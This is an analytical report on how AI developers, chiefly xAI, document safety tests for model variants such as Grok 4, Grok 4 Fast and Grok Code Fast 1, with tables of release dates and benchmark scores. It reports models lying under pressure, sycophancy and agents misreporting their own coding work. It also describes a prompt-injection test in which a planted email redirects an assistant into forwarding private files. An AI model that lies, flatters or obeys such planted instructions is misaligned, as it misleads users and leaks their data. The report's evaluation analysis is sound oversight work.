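# How xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Other Developers Document the Versions of Their AI Models

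## What is a model variant, and which documents can cover it?

A large language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training. Developers usually release more than one model. xAI offers Grok in standard, fast and reasoning versions, Meta publishes Llama in several sizes, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released small models alongside its large ones. Alibaba has released many Qwen models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 they made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Each of these versions is a variant, meaning that it differs from others in its family in size, training, reasoning mode, specialisation, configuration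 or date, and that the developer offers it under its own name or setting. The flagship is the most capable general-purpose model in the family at the time of release.

Developers also publish the results of safety tests, which check whether a model behaves harmfully, has dangerous capabilities or complies with attempts to misuse it. Each result applies to the version tested, and how much it reveals about other versions depends on how they differ. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) leaves that question aside. It graded thirteen companies on a hundred indicators each, but covered only one flagship model per company, including Grok 3 for xAI, Llama 4 for Meta, DeepSeek-R1 for DeepSeek and Qwen 3 for Alibaba.

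### How one family becomes many products

A developer can change a model's parameters, or keep them and change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools the model can call, the filters on its inputs and outputs, or the amount of computation it uses for an answer. Changing the parameters puts every earlier safety result in question. If the parameters stay the same, so does the model's knowledge, and a test of what it knows about pathogens probably still holds. But the other changes can easily shift its propensities, meaning how often it lies, flatters or complies with a bad request.

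The most familiar variants are size tiers, where a developer trains networks with different numbers of parameters, usually by much the same recipe, and offers the small ones as cheaper options. Small models store less knowledge, which tends to lower their scores for dangerous capability, but they may also be worse at recognising requests they should refuse. *aiXamine* (2026) compares sizes within the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families (Gemma is Google's). Models in each family share an architecture and post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The comparison suggests that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. If so, a flagship's refusal score overstates how reliably the smallest model in its family refuses.

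A base model is a model before post-training. It continues whatever text it receives and has had little or no training in refusal, so refusal results for the chat version give almost no information about the base model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify, because some developers release both the base and chat versions.

Coding versions usually differ from the general-purpose model in both their training and the environment they run in. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes codex-1, a version of the company's o3 model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) on real coding tasks, and ran each copy in its own cloud container without internet access. The container limits what the model can do with any hacking skill it gains from the training. Seven months later, OpenAI's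 *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) claimed significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities for GPT-5.2-Codex. A coding version may therefore exceed the general-purpose model in a capability that safety tests check for because it helps attackers as well as defenders. Vision versions raise a different problem, because an image can contain a harmful instruction that a text-only test doesn't cover.

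A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. The developer often starts from an existing small model, sometimes another company's. Chae and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models fall under the licence terms of their original base models as well as the permissive MIT licence. Safety results for the large model or the original small model don't automatically apply to the distilled one, because the new training can overwrite the small model's behaviour without passing on all of the large model's. Many developers don't disclose in any standard form which models a distilled model came from, so downstream users can't tell where its refusals came from.

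Compression, or quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The effect on safety can depend heavily on how many bits are kept. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), one model's safety score fell from 40% to 10% after compression to 4 bits, with reasoning capped at 512 tokens (word fragments), while 8-bit versions lost only 3–7%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) presents evidence that a compressed model can still do well on ordinary benchmarks after becoming less safe. That evidence comes from six models in the 7-billion-parameter class or below, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of the largest systems.

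"Fast" is a commercial label that may stand for a smaller model, a compressed one, or the flagship with less reasoning, which is the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, over 20 runs each, Grok 4 averaged 24.2 and Grok 4 Fast averaged 70.0. Turning reasoning on lowered Grok 4 Fast's average to 54.0, still above every competing model in the test. This is only one claim and one numerical measure, and all the models handled the two control statements correctly. Still, anyone who had tested only standard Grok 4 would have greatly underestimated the rating Grok 4 Fast gave the claim. Longer reasoning also went with higher safety scores in the compression experiment above, so the reasoning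 setting should count as a separate variant.

In a multi-agent version, several copies of a model divide up a task and combine their work. This version may have the same parameters as the single model, but its coordinating instructions, tools and total computation differ. Testing one copy won't show whether the group completes a harmful task whose separate parts look innocent. Developers seldom publish tests of the whole system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents, products that carry out tasks with limited supervision, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four.

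A model with a single name can behave differently depending on how people access it. Most researchers test through the API, which lets software send requests directly, while most people use a website or an app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, so there is no simple way to correct API results to match the chat interface.

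The last kind of variant, an update under an unchanged name, is the hardest to see. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that a provider can point an existing API name at a new checkpoint (one saved state of a model's parameters). When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint twice, two months apart, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Some difference between runs is noise, but in earlier work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, repeated runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, far too little to explain a reversal.

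On the web, Grok 4's ratings of the ethnonationalist claim ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of a change. A new system prompt or an unannounced switch of the website to a different model could explain these numbers, but outsiders can't tell which.

### The documents a reader will meet

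*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its two examples cover a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier, and it focuses mainly on having developers break down error rates by groups such as race and sex. One prompt, directly relevant to variants, is for the model's version and its differences from earlier ones. The template predates general-purpose chatbots. It has a place for ethics but, as *EvalCards* (2025) observes, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

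On Hugging Face, each set of downloadable weights can carry a text file that the site displays as its model card. In its *Model Cards* documentation, Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe the model, its uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its evaluation results. Labels in the file can mark a model as a fine-tune (a version with extra training), an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), a merge or a quantized version of a named base model, and can link to a newer release. The page is therefore often the best place to learn which model a variant came from, but it is a less dependable source of safety results. *Building a model card* states that cards are not required. Hugging Face also advises uploaders to consider a separate repository for quantized versions, and that repository's page may not repeat the safety information.

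Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a card and 376 had what they class as safety-specific fields. The second figure is best treated as an upper limit on how many had safety documentation. They searched for safety-related keywords, and many of the passages they found were general warnings that a model may produce harmful content, without describing any test. In this report, safety documentation includes published test results but not such warnings.

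A technical report describes a model's architecture, training and benchmark scores. One report often introduces a whole family of models, and it may or may not include a chapter on safety tests. A system card is a longer report that focuses on safety tests and the safeguards of the finished product. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed recent examples and reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers attacks by outside testers, biological and cybersecurity risk, deception and sycophancy, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 adds risks from autonomous action and studies of the model's internal workings.

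A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. xAI calls its Grok 4.1 document a model card, but it concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, which are system-card topics. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for usage information. Their automated scoring, which gives safety topics the most weight, rates xAI's documentation about 80% complete, while Wan and colleagues' Index gives the company 14 out of 100. The two assessments use different methods and cover different models, and the Index also includes training data, computing resources and use after release, about which xAI discloses little. A company's overall transparency score is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular variant has safety results.

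An addendum extends an existing system card to a new sibling. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) says that GPT-5-Codex was trained on real coding tasks, and it separates safeguards in the model, such as special training on harmful tasks, from safeguards in the product. An addendum can leave unclear how siblings are related. In *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) first described the model as a fine-tuned GPT-5, then corrected himself because OpenAI calls it only a "version of GPT-5". For the later GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI issued a full system card and compared the model's scores for disallowed content with those of GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general-purpose sibling.

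### Four levels of coverage

The main question for a given variant is whether any of these documents contains safety results for it. For example, an invented family called Heron has four models, named Max, Mini, Code and Fast. In March, the developer replaces the checkpoint behind the name Heron Code.

| Variant | What the developer has published | Level of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Heron Max | A system card with separate results for Max and Mini | Shared assessment |
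| Heron Mini | The same system card | Shared assessment |
| Heron Code | An addendum with Code's own test results | Own assessment |
| Heron Fast | A release note that relies on Max's results and gives no new ones | Inherited assessment |
| Heron Code, March update | A change-log entry about speed | No published assessment |

The word "separate" does the work in the first two rows. If the developer printed one pooled score for "the Heron models", nobody could tell how Mini had done, and the assessment would not count as shared. Heron Fast's position rests on a single sentence in the release note. Without it, Fast would have no published assessment, since a reader's own guess that siblings behave alike is no substitute for the developer's claim. The March update gets a row because coverage belongs to a checkpoint and its configuration, whatever the name on the product. (Laws have their own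 tests for when a modified model counts as a new one.)

The levels don't measure the quality of an assessment. A variant's own assessment might consist of two refusal scores, while an inherited one might rest on a thorough study of a flagship that barely differs from the variant.

### When a search finds nothing

The fourth level is a claim of absence, which is easy to get wrong. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licences, so a person who looked only at the download pages would conclude that no policy existed. A claim of absence therefore has to list the places searched. These should include at least the developer's website, the page for the weights, the code repository and any technical reports, in both Chinese and English if the developer is Chinese. The claim also needs a date, because developers may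 publish documents after the model, as xAI did with Grok 4's card, and pages can change or disappear. For Heron, a proper claim would be that a search of these four places on 7 October 2026 found no safety results for the March update of Heron Code.

Even a careful search can miss public information about a model. Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent look for public information on the hundred indicators for six companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the people had found on 8. Most of what the people missed concerned how companies distribute and police their models, information that is scattered across many pages. They seldom missed anything about training, which is usually covered in a few long documents. A search could therefore well miss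 a short note about a minor variant, even though a flagship's system card is hard to overlook.

Even a confirmed lack of publication would not show that the developer ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues use separate entries in their agent index: "None found" where they located no public information, "None" where they had confirmed the absence, and "Not applicable" where the question did not fit the product. They archived their web sources, had a second person review every entry and gave companies four weeks to send corrections. "No published assessment" corresponds to "None found". Concluding "not tested" requires a statement from the developer, and such statements are scarce. Only four of thirty developers sent substantive comments on the agent index.

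## When did safety documents for each Grok model appear?

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, together with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive multi-agent version. Neither had a safety document at launch, and no safety results for Grok 4 were available in mid-July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch, so a model card was probably available by the end of August.

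### Six weeks without a card

The card is marked "last updated", so there may have been an earlier edition. Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that xAI had published no card and had not answered questions about whether one existed or would follow. If xAI posted the August edition on its printed date, the first card came out between 8 and 42 days after Grok 4's launch.

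xAI had promised less than some of its competitors. According to Nolan, several leading companies agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not publicly join them. It did sign up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which included disclosing a model's capabilities and inappropriate uses, and being transparent about risk assessments and their outcomes. Nolan's summary of the Seoul text mentions no deadline, so it's hard to name a day on which xAI would have broken it.

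Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a break with what other major laboratories did. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. Nolan found no safety information from xAI for Grok 4 or earlier versions. Most of the leading laboratories had published at least some for their most powerful models, although Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready.

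Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but gave no results. The August card contains such results for biology, chemistry and hacking, which fits his account, but xAI doesn't date the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they came before the launch. Hendrycks also answered only part of Marks's question, because tests of dangerous capability don't cover propensities such as lying.

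Grok 4 had changed by the time the card appeared. Soon after launch, users noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. When asked for its surname, it could search the web and answer "MechaHitler", a name an earlier Grok had used for itself the week before. xAI announced that it had "tweaked the prompts" to deal with both problems. In the card, xAI reports results for the versions "now available to our customers" and credits the system prompt with much of the improvement in refusals and honesty. The results therefore describe Grok 4 as it was in August, and the July version could have scored quite differently.

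The card also does not mention Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's views, one of the undocumented behaviours Marks had pointed to. xAI's test for political bias compares the tone of answers to mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A model could do well on that test and still look up Musk's views before answering.

### The dates from Grok 3 to Grok 4.8

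The table lists the release date of each Grok language model and the date of its card. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the newer cards use the name SpaceXAI. For Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.7, "none found" is based on only one or two web searches in late 2026, so a card for either model may exist. "Unresolved" marks versions that had no dedicated search.

| Version | Release | Card date | Gap in days | Level of coverage |
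|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini | February 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | – | No published assessment at that date |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 ("last updated") | 42 | Shared (API and web versions) |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 9 July 2025 | Not named in the Grok 4 card | – | No published assessment found |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 26 August 2025 ("last updated") | Launch day unconfirmed | Own |
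| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | Launch day unconfirmed | Own |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025, after a silent rollout from 1 November | 17 November 2025 | 0, or 16 from the start of the silent rollout | Shared (more than one column of results) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | None found | – | No published assessment found |
| Grok 4.20, beta | Before 7 April 2026 | No separate results in the April card | – | No published assessment found |
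| Grok 4.20 | In consumer apps by 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unknown | Shared (single-agent and multi-agent) |
| Grok 4.3 | Before mid-July 2026 | Unresolved | – | Unresolved |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | Own |
| Grok Build running Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Grok 4.5 card, revision of 20 July 2026 | – | Inherited, for refusals and related tests |
| grok-build-0.1 | Withdrawn 19 November 2026 | Unresolved | – | Unresolved |
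| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 | Own |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None found | – | No published assessment found |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited beta, November 2026 | Unresolved | – | Unresolved |

xAI became much faster after Grok 4. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) carries a date only six days after that of the Grok 4 card, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September, the month in which the model came out. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the official launch. None of the later gaps that can be measured from an official launch comes close to 42 days.

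Grok 4.5 was a partial step back. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it launched on 8 July 2026, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that the model launched without a card, though the article may be machine-written and puts the launch a day later than Axios does. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a separate document about training data, gives 14 July as the date the company placed the model on the European market.

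xAI had therefore published the safety card by the time European customers got the model, but six days after the first users did. For Grok 4.6, the launch, the card and the European release all came on 12 August. The Grok 4 card also covers versions available to customers "including in the EU". This suggests that xAI may time its cards to the European release, but three cases are too few to establish it.

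### Cards that change after publication

The date on a model card may not show later changes. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on launch day, as its *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) confirms, and revised it five days later, on 17 August. The changelog lists corrected results for a suite of hacking tests, for self-harm and for MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure.

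Unlike that revision, the 20 July edition of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has no changelog, although some numbers differ from those published six days earlier. For example, Grok 4.5's score on a search benchmark called DeepSearchQA fell from 85.3% to 38.4%. This looks like a copying error, because the new scores for Grok and a competing model match those the same edition gives for RelBench, an unrelated database benchmark. DeepSearchQA measures capability and has little to do with safety, but anyone citing one of these cards needs to record the revision date as well as the title.

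### Versions with no card, or none yet found

Grok 4.1 Fast is the most puzzling gap. Microsoft resells the model through its Azure cloud service, and its catalogue page *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* directs customers to "the xAI Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning model card" for details of risks and safeguards. One general search and one search for that card by name failed to find it. Microsoft may mean its own catalogue entry, since it also uses "model card" for an Azure page with a benchmark tab. Or xAI may have given Microsoft a document that it never published. Neither would give the public safety results from xAI. The absence matters more than usual because Microsoft's own tests found the model less safe than others it sells in the same way.

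The Grok 4.1 card, published two days before Grok 4.1 Fast came out, may not cover the fast version. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast*, another reseller's page, attributes the model's advantage over Grok 4 Fast mainly to specialised training for agentic work, in which the model takes a series of actions with tools. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* page also describes specialised post-training, which can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

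At the time of the API launch, Grok was attracting ridicule for absurdly flattering answers about Musk. VentureBeat noted that Musk's response did not clarify whether the API versions differed meaningfully from the consumer version that had produced those answers. Without a statement from xAI that the Grok 4.1 results apply, Grok 4.1 Fast doesn't meet the definition of an inherited assessment. (The release date is also shaky: 19 November comes from AI Viewer's *xAI* listing, an aggregator page.)

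Grok 4 Fast had better documentation than its successor, Grok 4.1 Fast. It has its own card from xAI, and Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page gives figures for refusals, honesty and dangerous capabilities. Customers who upgraded to Grok 4.1 Fast therefore seem to have lost access to developer safety results for the model they were using.

Grok 4.7 is a larger omission if it has no card, and one dedicated search found none. BriefTea's news digest *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* reported that xAI released it on Monday 21 September 2026 with a larger base model than its predecessor's. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* page offers it to business customers. BriefTea also reported that xAI published test results alongside the launch, including a rise from 53% to 64% in electrical engineering. The 53% matches a figure in the Grok 4.6 card, so the 64% could come from a Grok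 4.7 card that the search missed, though a launch post is at least as likely a source.

SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6* describes Grok 4.6 as the Grok 4.5 checkpoint with additional post-training and fine-tuning. Although this was a comparatively small change, xAI gave Grok 4.6 a full card. Oddly, on the current evidence, the later move to a larger base model received less safety documentation.

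It is too early to say even that a search found no safety document for Grok 4.3. Google Cloud lists the model for sale, and SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.5 with it on office work and AI research in the Grok 4.5 card. The card's safety sections contain no Grok 4.3 results, so it shows how much more capable Grok 4.5 is but not which model refuses more harmful requests.

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists Grok 4 Heavy at $300 a month, ten times the price of standard Grok 4. xAI names only the API and web versions in the Grok 4 card and doesn't claim that the results extend to Heavy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes some multi-agent results, but it covers a different model and came out nearly nine months after Heavy's launch.

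xAI has used the name "Grok Build" for more than one thing. It began as a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and Grok 4.5 became its default model in July 2026. SpaceXAI states that the Grok 4.5 card's results for general output safety, which include refusals and child safety, "also apply to Grok Build", but it says this only about that part of the card. The name was also used for an API model, grok-build-0.1, which Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reports was withdrawn on 19 November.

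On 30 November, the company gave the name to Cursor, the coding editor it had acquired. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the terminal tool now uses Cursor's software to coordinate its agents and can run models from Anthropic and Google. The July claim can't cover those companies' models, and it predates the new coordinating software even when the tool runs Grok.

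### Models that reach users before their official release

The gaps in the table would be longer if they were measured from when a model first reached users. The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast* describes a silent rollout of early Grok 4.1 builds to live traffic between 1 and 14 November 2025. The rollout began 16 days before the card appeared, and users who received answers from the new builds had no way to know it.

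This period overlaps with the unexplained shift in ratings that Scarso and colleagues recorded on Grok's website. If the website switched models, Grok 4.1 is the obvious candidate. However, The AI Track is a weak source, and no evidence links the rollout to the conversations the researchers ran.

xAI also released Grok 4.20 before its documentation, first as a beta. When xAI published the card on 7 April 2026, the model was already available in the consumer web and mobile apps. The length of the gap is unknown because the beta has no reliable start date. xAI reports most results for the "final deployed checkpoint", while outside evaluators used an earlier snapshot. The card therefore gives little information about the version beta users had, especially if xAI updated the model during the beta.

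Musk announced a similar plan for Grok 4.8 in November 2026. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as planning "a soft rollout to Bot users" within days, while the model was still in reinforcement learning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* found no general release date. On 29 November, Big Hat Group described the model as in reported beta testing, with no public benchmark results. Because training was unfinished when Musk announced the rollout, a model card for the eventual release would probably describe a different checkpoint from the one the first users received.

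### What "each of our frontier models" leaves out

On its undated *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it publishes a detailed card for "each of our frontier models". The cards are meant to explain what a model is for, what it can and can't do, and how xAI tested its safety. The page doesn't define "frontier", which usually refers to the most capable models of the day.

If xAI's claim covers only its flagship models, it leaves out Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast but should still include Grok 3 and Grok 4.7. Nolan found no published safety testing for Grok 3, although xAI may have made the claim after that model's release. The search found no card for Grok 4.7. If one exists, xAI's record on flagships since Grok 4 would look fairly good, except that some cards were late and the question of Grok 4.3 remains open.

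The narrow reading fits xAI's own practice badly, though, because the company published cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, which are both cheaper than the flagship. Microsoft describes the non-reasoning Grok 4.1 Fast as a variant of xAI's "frontier tool-calling model". Microsoft is a reseller, so its wording doesn't bind xAI, but a customer could reasonably expect the promise to cover that model.

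Counting by model also leaves out variants that share a model's name. xAI could argue that Grok 4 Heavy is Grok 4 used in a different way and doesn't need its own card. Google Cloud sells reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.20, yet the Grok 4.20 card doesn't report separate results for them. Under this wording, xAI also wouldn't need a new card for a change to the system prompt, like the one it made days after launching Grok 4.

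The statement also doesn't include a deadline. xAI could say it had published a card for a model whether the card appeared on launch day, as it did for Grok 4.6, or six weeks later, as it may have for Grok 4.

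## What do the cards for Grok's fast, coding and multi-agent versions show?

Seven Grok cards, published between August 2025 (Grok 4) and August 2026 (Grok 4.6), contain enough results to compare versions. xAI reports that every version it tested refused at least 93% of harmful requests in ordinary chat. The versions differ much more in how often they lie under pressure, whether they carry out harmful tasks with tools, and how easily an outsider can hijack them. The coding version has the worst lying score, and the two newest cards leave out the tests for harmful tool use and hijacking.

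### How the three main tests work

MASK measures lying, as distinct from being wrong. For each of 1,000 questions, the tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be convenient and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. Suppose a model is acting as press officer for a tobacco company. If it tells a journalist that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but says in the neutral setting that it does, the answer to the journalist counts as a lie.

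In the Grok 4 card, xAI defines the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. If the model's neutral answers vary, its answer under pressure can't count as a lie, so a confused model may look more honest than a well-informed one.

The AgentHarm benchmark tests tool-using agents with plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment, and xAI reports how often the model complies. The benchmark can also add a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. xAI publishes only the results without jailbreaks, so its scores probably understate how often a determined attacker could get the model to comply.

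In AgentDojo, the model has a legitimate task and someone else tries to divert it. For example, an assistant sorting a user's inbox might open an email with an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the planted instruction. The AgentDojo score matters most for products that read text from untrusted sources, including nearly all coding agents.

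### The results in common units

xAI gives the dishonesty rate as 0.43 for Grok 4 and 71.9 for Grok Code Fast 1. The first number is a fraction and the second a percentage. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI even lists a persuasion score of 0.12 directly above a biology score of 39.0. The 0.12 is almost certainly 12%, since Grok 4 has the same score in a card that uses fractions throughout.

The table converts the scores to percentages, except for the original political bias test, which is scored from 0 to 1. Lower is better in every column, and a dash means the card has no result.

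| Version | MASK (lying) | AgentHarm (harmful tasks) | AgentDojo (hijacking) | Political bias | Sycophancy | Checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | 43% | 14% | 2% | 0.36 | 7% | Version on offer in August 2025 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% | – | – | Final |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 47% | 8% | 0% | 0.79 | 10% | Near-final |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 63% | 10% | 3% | 0.89 | 13% | Near-final |
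| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 49% | 14% | 5% | – | 19% | Not stated |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 46% | 4% | 1% | – | 23% | Not stated |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% (modified test) | 30% | 33% | – | 4% | Final |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | – | – | – | – | 3% | Final |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (new grading) | – | – | 20.4% (new test) | 0.01% (new test) | Final |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (new grading) | – | – | – | 0.04% (new test) | Final |

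The cards give no margins of error for these scores. With 1,000 questions, chance could move a MASK result by about three percentage points in either direction, so it may explain part of the difference between Grok 4 and the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. The difference between Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 is far too large to be due to chance alone.

Grok 4 Fast stands out for political bias. For each pair of mirrored questions, another model scores the difference in tone between Grok's two answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Grok 4 Fast's averages of 0.79 and 0.89 mean that at least 58% and 78% of the pairs, respectively, got the maximum score, compared with at most 36% for Grok 4. xAI doesn't discuss the increase, although the same card says it tests for bias because Grok's answers on X may alter public discourse. The increase fits the experiment by Scarso and colleagues, in which Grok 4 Fast gave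 an ethnonationalist claim much more credibility than Grok 4 did.

Given that reason for testing, it's odd that xAI published Grok 4's bias score only for the API version. The web version, which the public uses, has results for refusals and for biology and chemistry knowledge, but none for lying, hijacking or bias.

How well a score describes the released model also depends on which checkpoint xAI tested. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI ran the behaviour tests on the final release checkpoint and the dual-use tests on a near-release one. It ran every Grok 4 Fast test on a near-final checkpoint and doesn't describe what changed afterwards. Those scores therefore describe a model that customers never used, though it was probably similar to the released one. The lying and refusal rates are the most likely to have changed.

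### xAI's argument for releasing Grok Code Fast 1

xAI designed Grok Code Fast 1 to write software inside an agentic harness, a program that passes information between the user, the model and its tools. The company acknowledges that the model lies more than Grok 4 but considers this acceptable, for two reasons. The model has weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, so xAI judges the overall risk of malicious use and loss of control to be low. xAI also doesn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so it sees no serious concern in the MASK result.

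xAI's figures support the capability claim. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% on troubleshooting virology experiments, where Grok 4 scored 60%, and 52.7% on a chemistry test where Grok 4 scored 83%. It solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in a set called CyBench, about half of Grok 4's 43%. xAI ran these tests with tools available and safeguards removed, which should bring out most of what the model can do. The near-release checkpoint is a small worry with gaps this wide. Still, the model beat the human expert score of 22.1% on the virology test, so it isn't weak in absolute terms.

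Limited knowledge of virology reduces the help a criminal can get from the model, but it doesn't protect users from being lied to. The MASK score concerns this second harm, in which an ordinary user relies on a statement that the model "believes" to be false.

xAI's expectation about how people will use the model is more relevant, but the company undercuts it in the same card. To explain why it ran its general safety tests on a coding model, xAI writes that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model" in a harness or through the API. If that use was likely enough to justify the test, it should also count when xAI interprets the result. xAI could fairly reply that a possible use need not be a common one. However, it publishes no usage figures and describes no restriction that would keep API customers to coding.

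Honesty also matters in coding, because a programmer who delegates a task needs to know whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. SpaceXAI later built FalseClaimBench, a benchmark that compares an agent's account of its work with the state of the files. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI reports that 84% of that model's claims were fully true.

There is no figure for how often Grok Code Fast 1 misreports its own coding work. xAI ran MASK on the model through the API without a harness, so the 71.9% result doesn't measure this. The true rate might be much lower, but xAI needed evidence of that to dismiss the concern.

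The AgentDojo result is probably more worrying for a coding product, and neither of xAI's reasons addresses it. Coding agents read documentation, error messages and files written by strangers, which can contain planted instructions. More than a quarter of the attacks succeeded against Grok Code Fast 1, compared with 2% against Grok 4. An agent doesn't need expert hacking skills to send an attacker a password file. Yet xAI claims to "observe robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation", the same words it used for Grok 4.

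xAI suggests that safety training may have caused some of the lying. The training teaches the model to answer every request that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited, and a request to say something untrue often isn't prohibited. This is plausible, and it would mean that training against one kind of misuse made the model less honest. xAI doesn't report an experiment that would confirm it.

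xAI left out the political bias, persuasion and sycophancy evaluations that it had run on Grok 4. Omitting political bias seems reasonable for a tool that only writes code, but less so for one that can also chat. Omitting sycophancy is harder to justify, because programmers often suggest causes for bugs, and a model that agrees with wrong suggestions will waste time or damage working code.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the 50% limit on dishonesty in xAI's risk framework and that the company didn't directly acknowledge this. According to the post, xAI had published the framework the week before it announced the model. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, at 63%, would also exceed the limit if it applied to each mode separately.

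### What one honesty instruction did to Grok 4 Fast

xAI reports MASK results for Grok 4 Fast under two system prompts. One was the prompt it deployed. The other had an extra line telling the model to answer factual questions truthfully, not to mislead the user, and to give a brief reminder of the truth if asked to present incorrect information.

The extra line cut dishonesty from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, but only from 63% to 54% with reasoning off. A reasoning model may benefit more because it can consider the instruction before it answers. xAI notes in the Grok 4 card that the model's reasoning sometimes mentions acting honestly.

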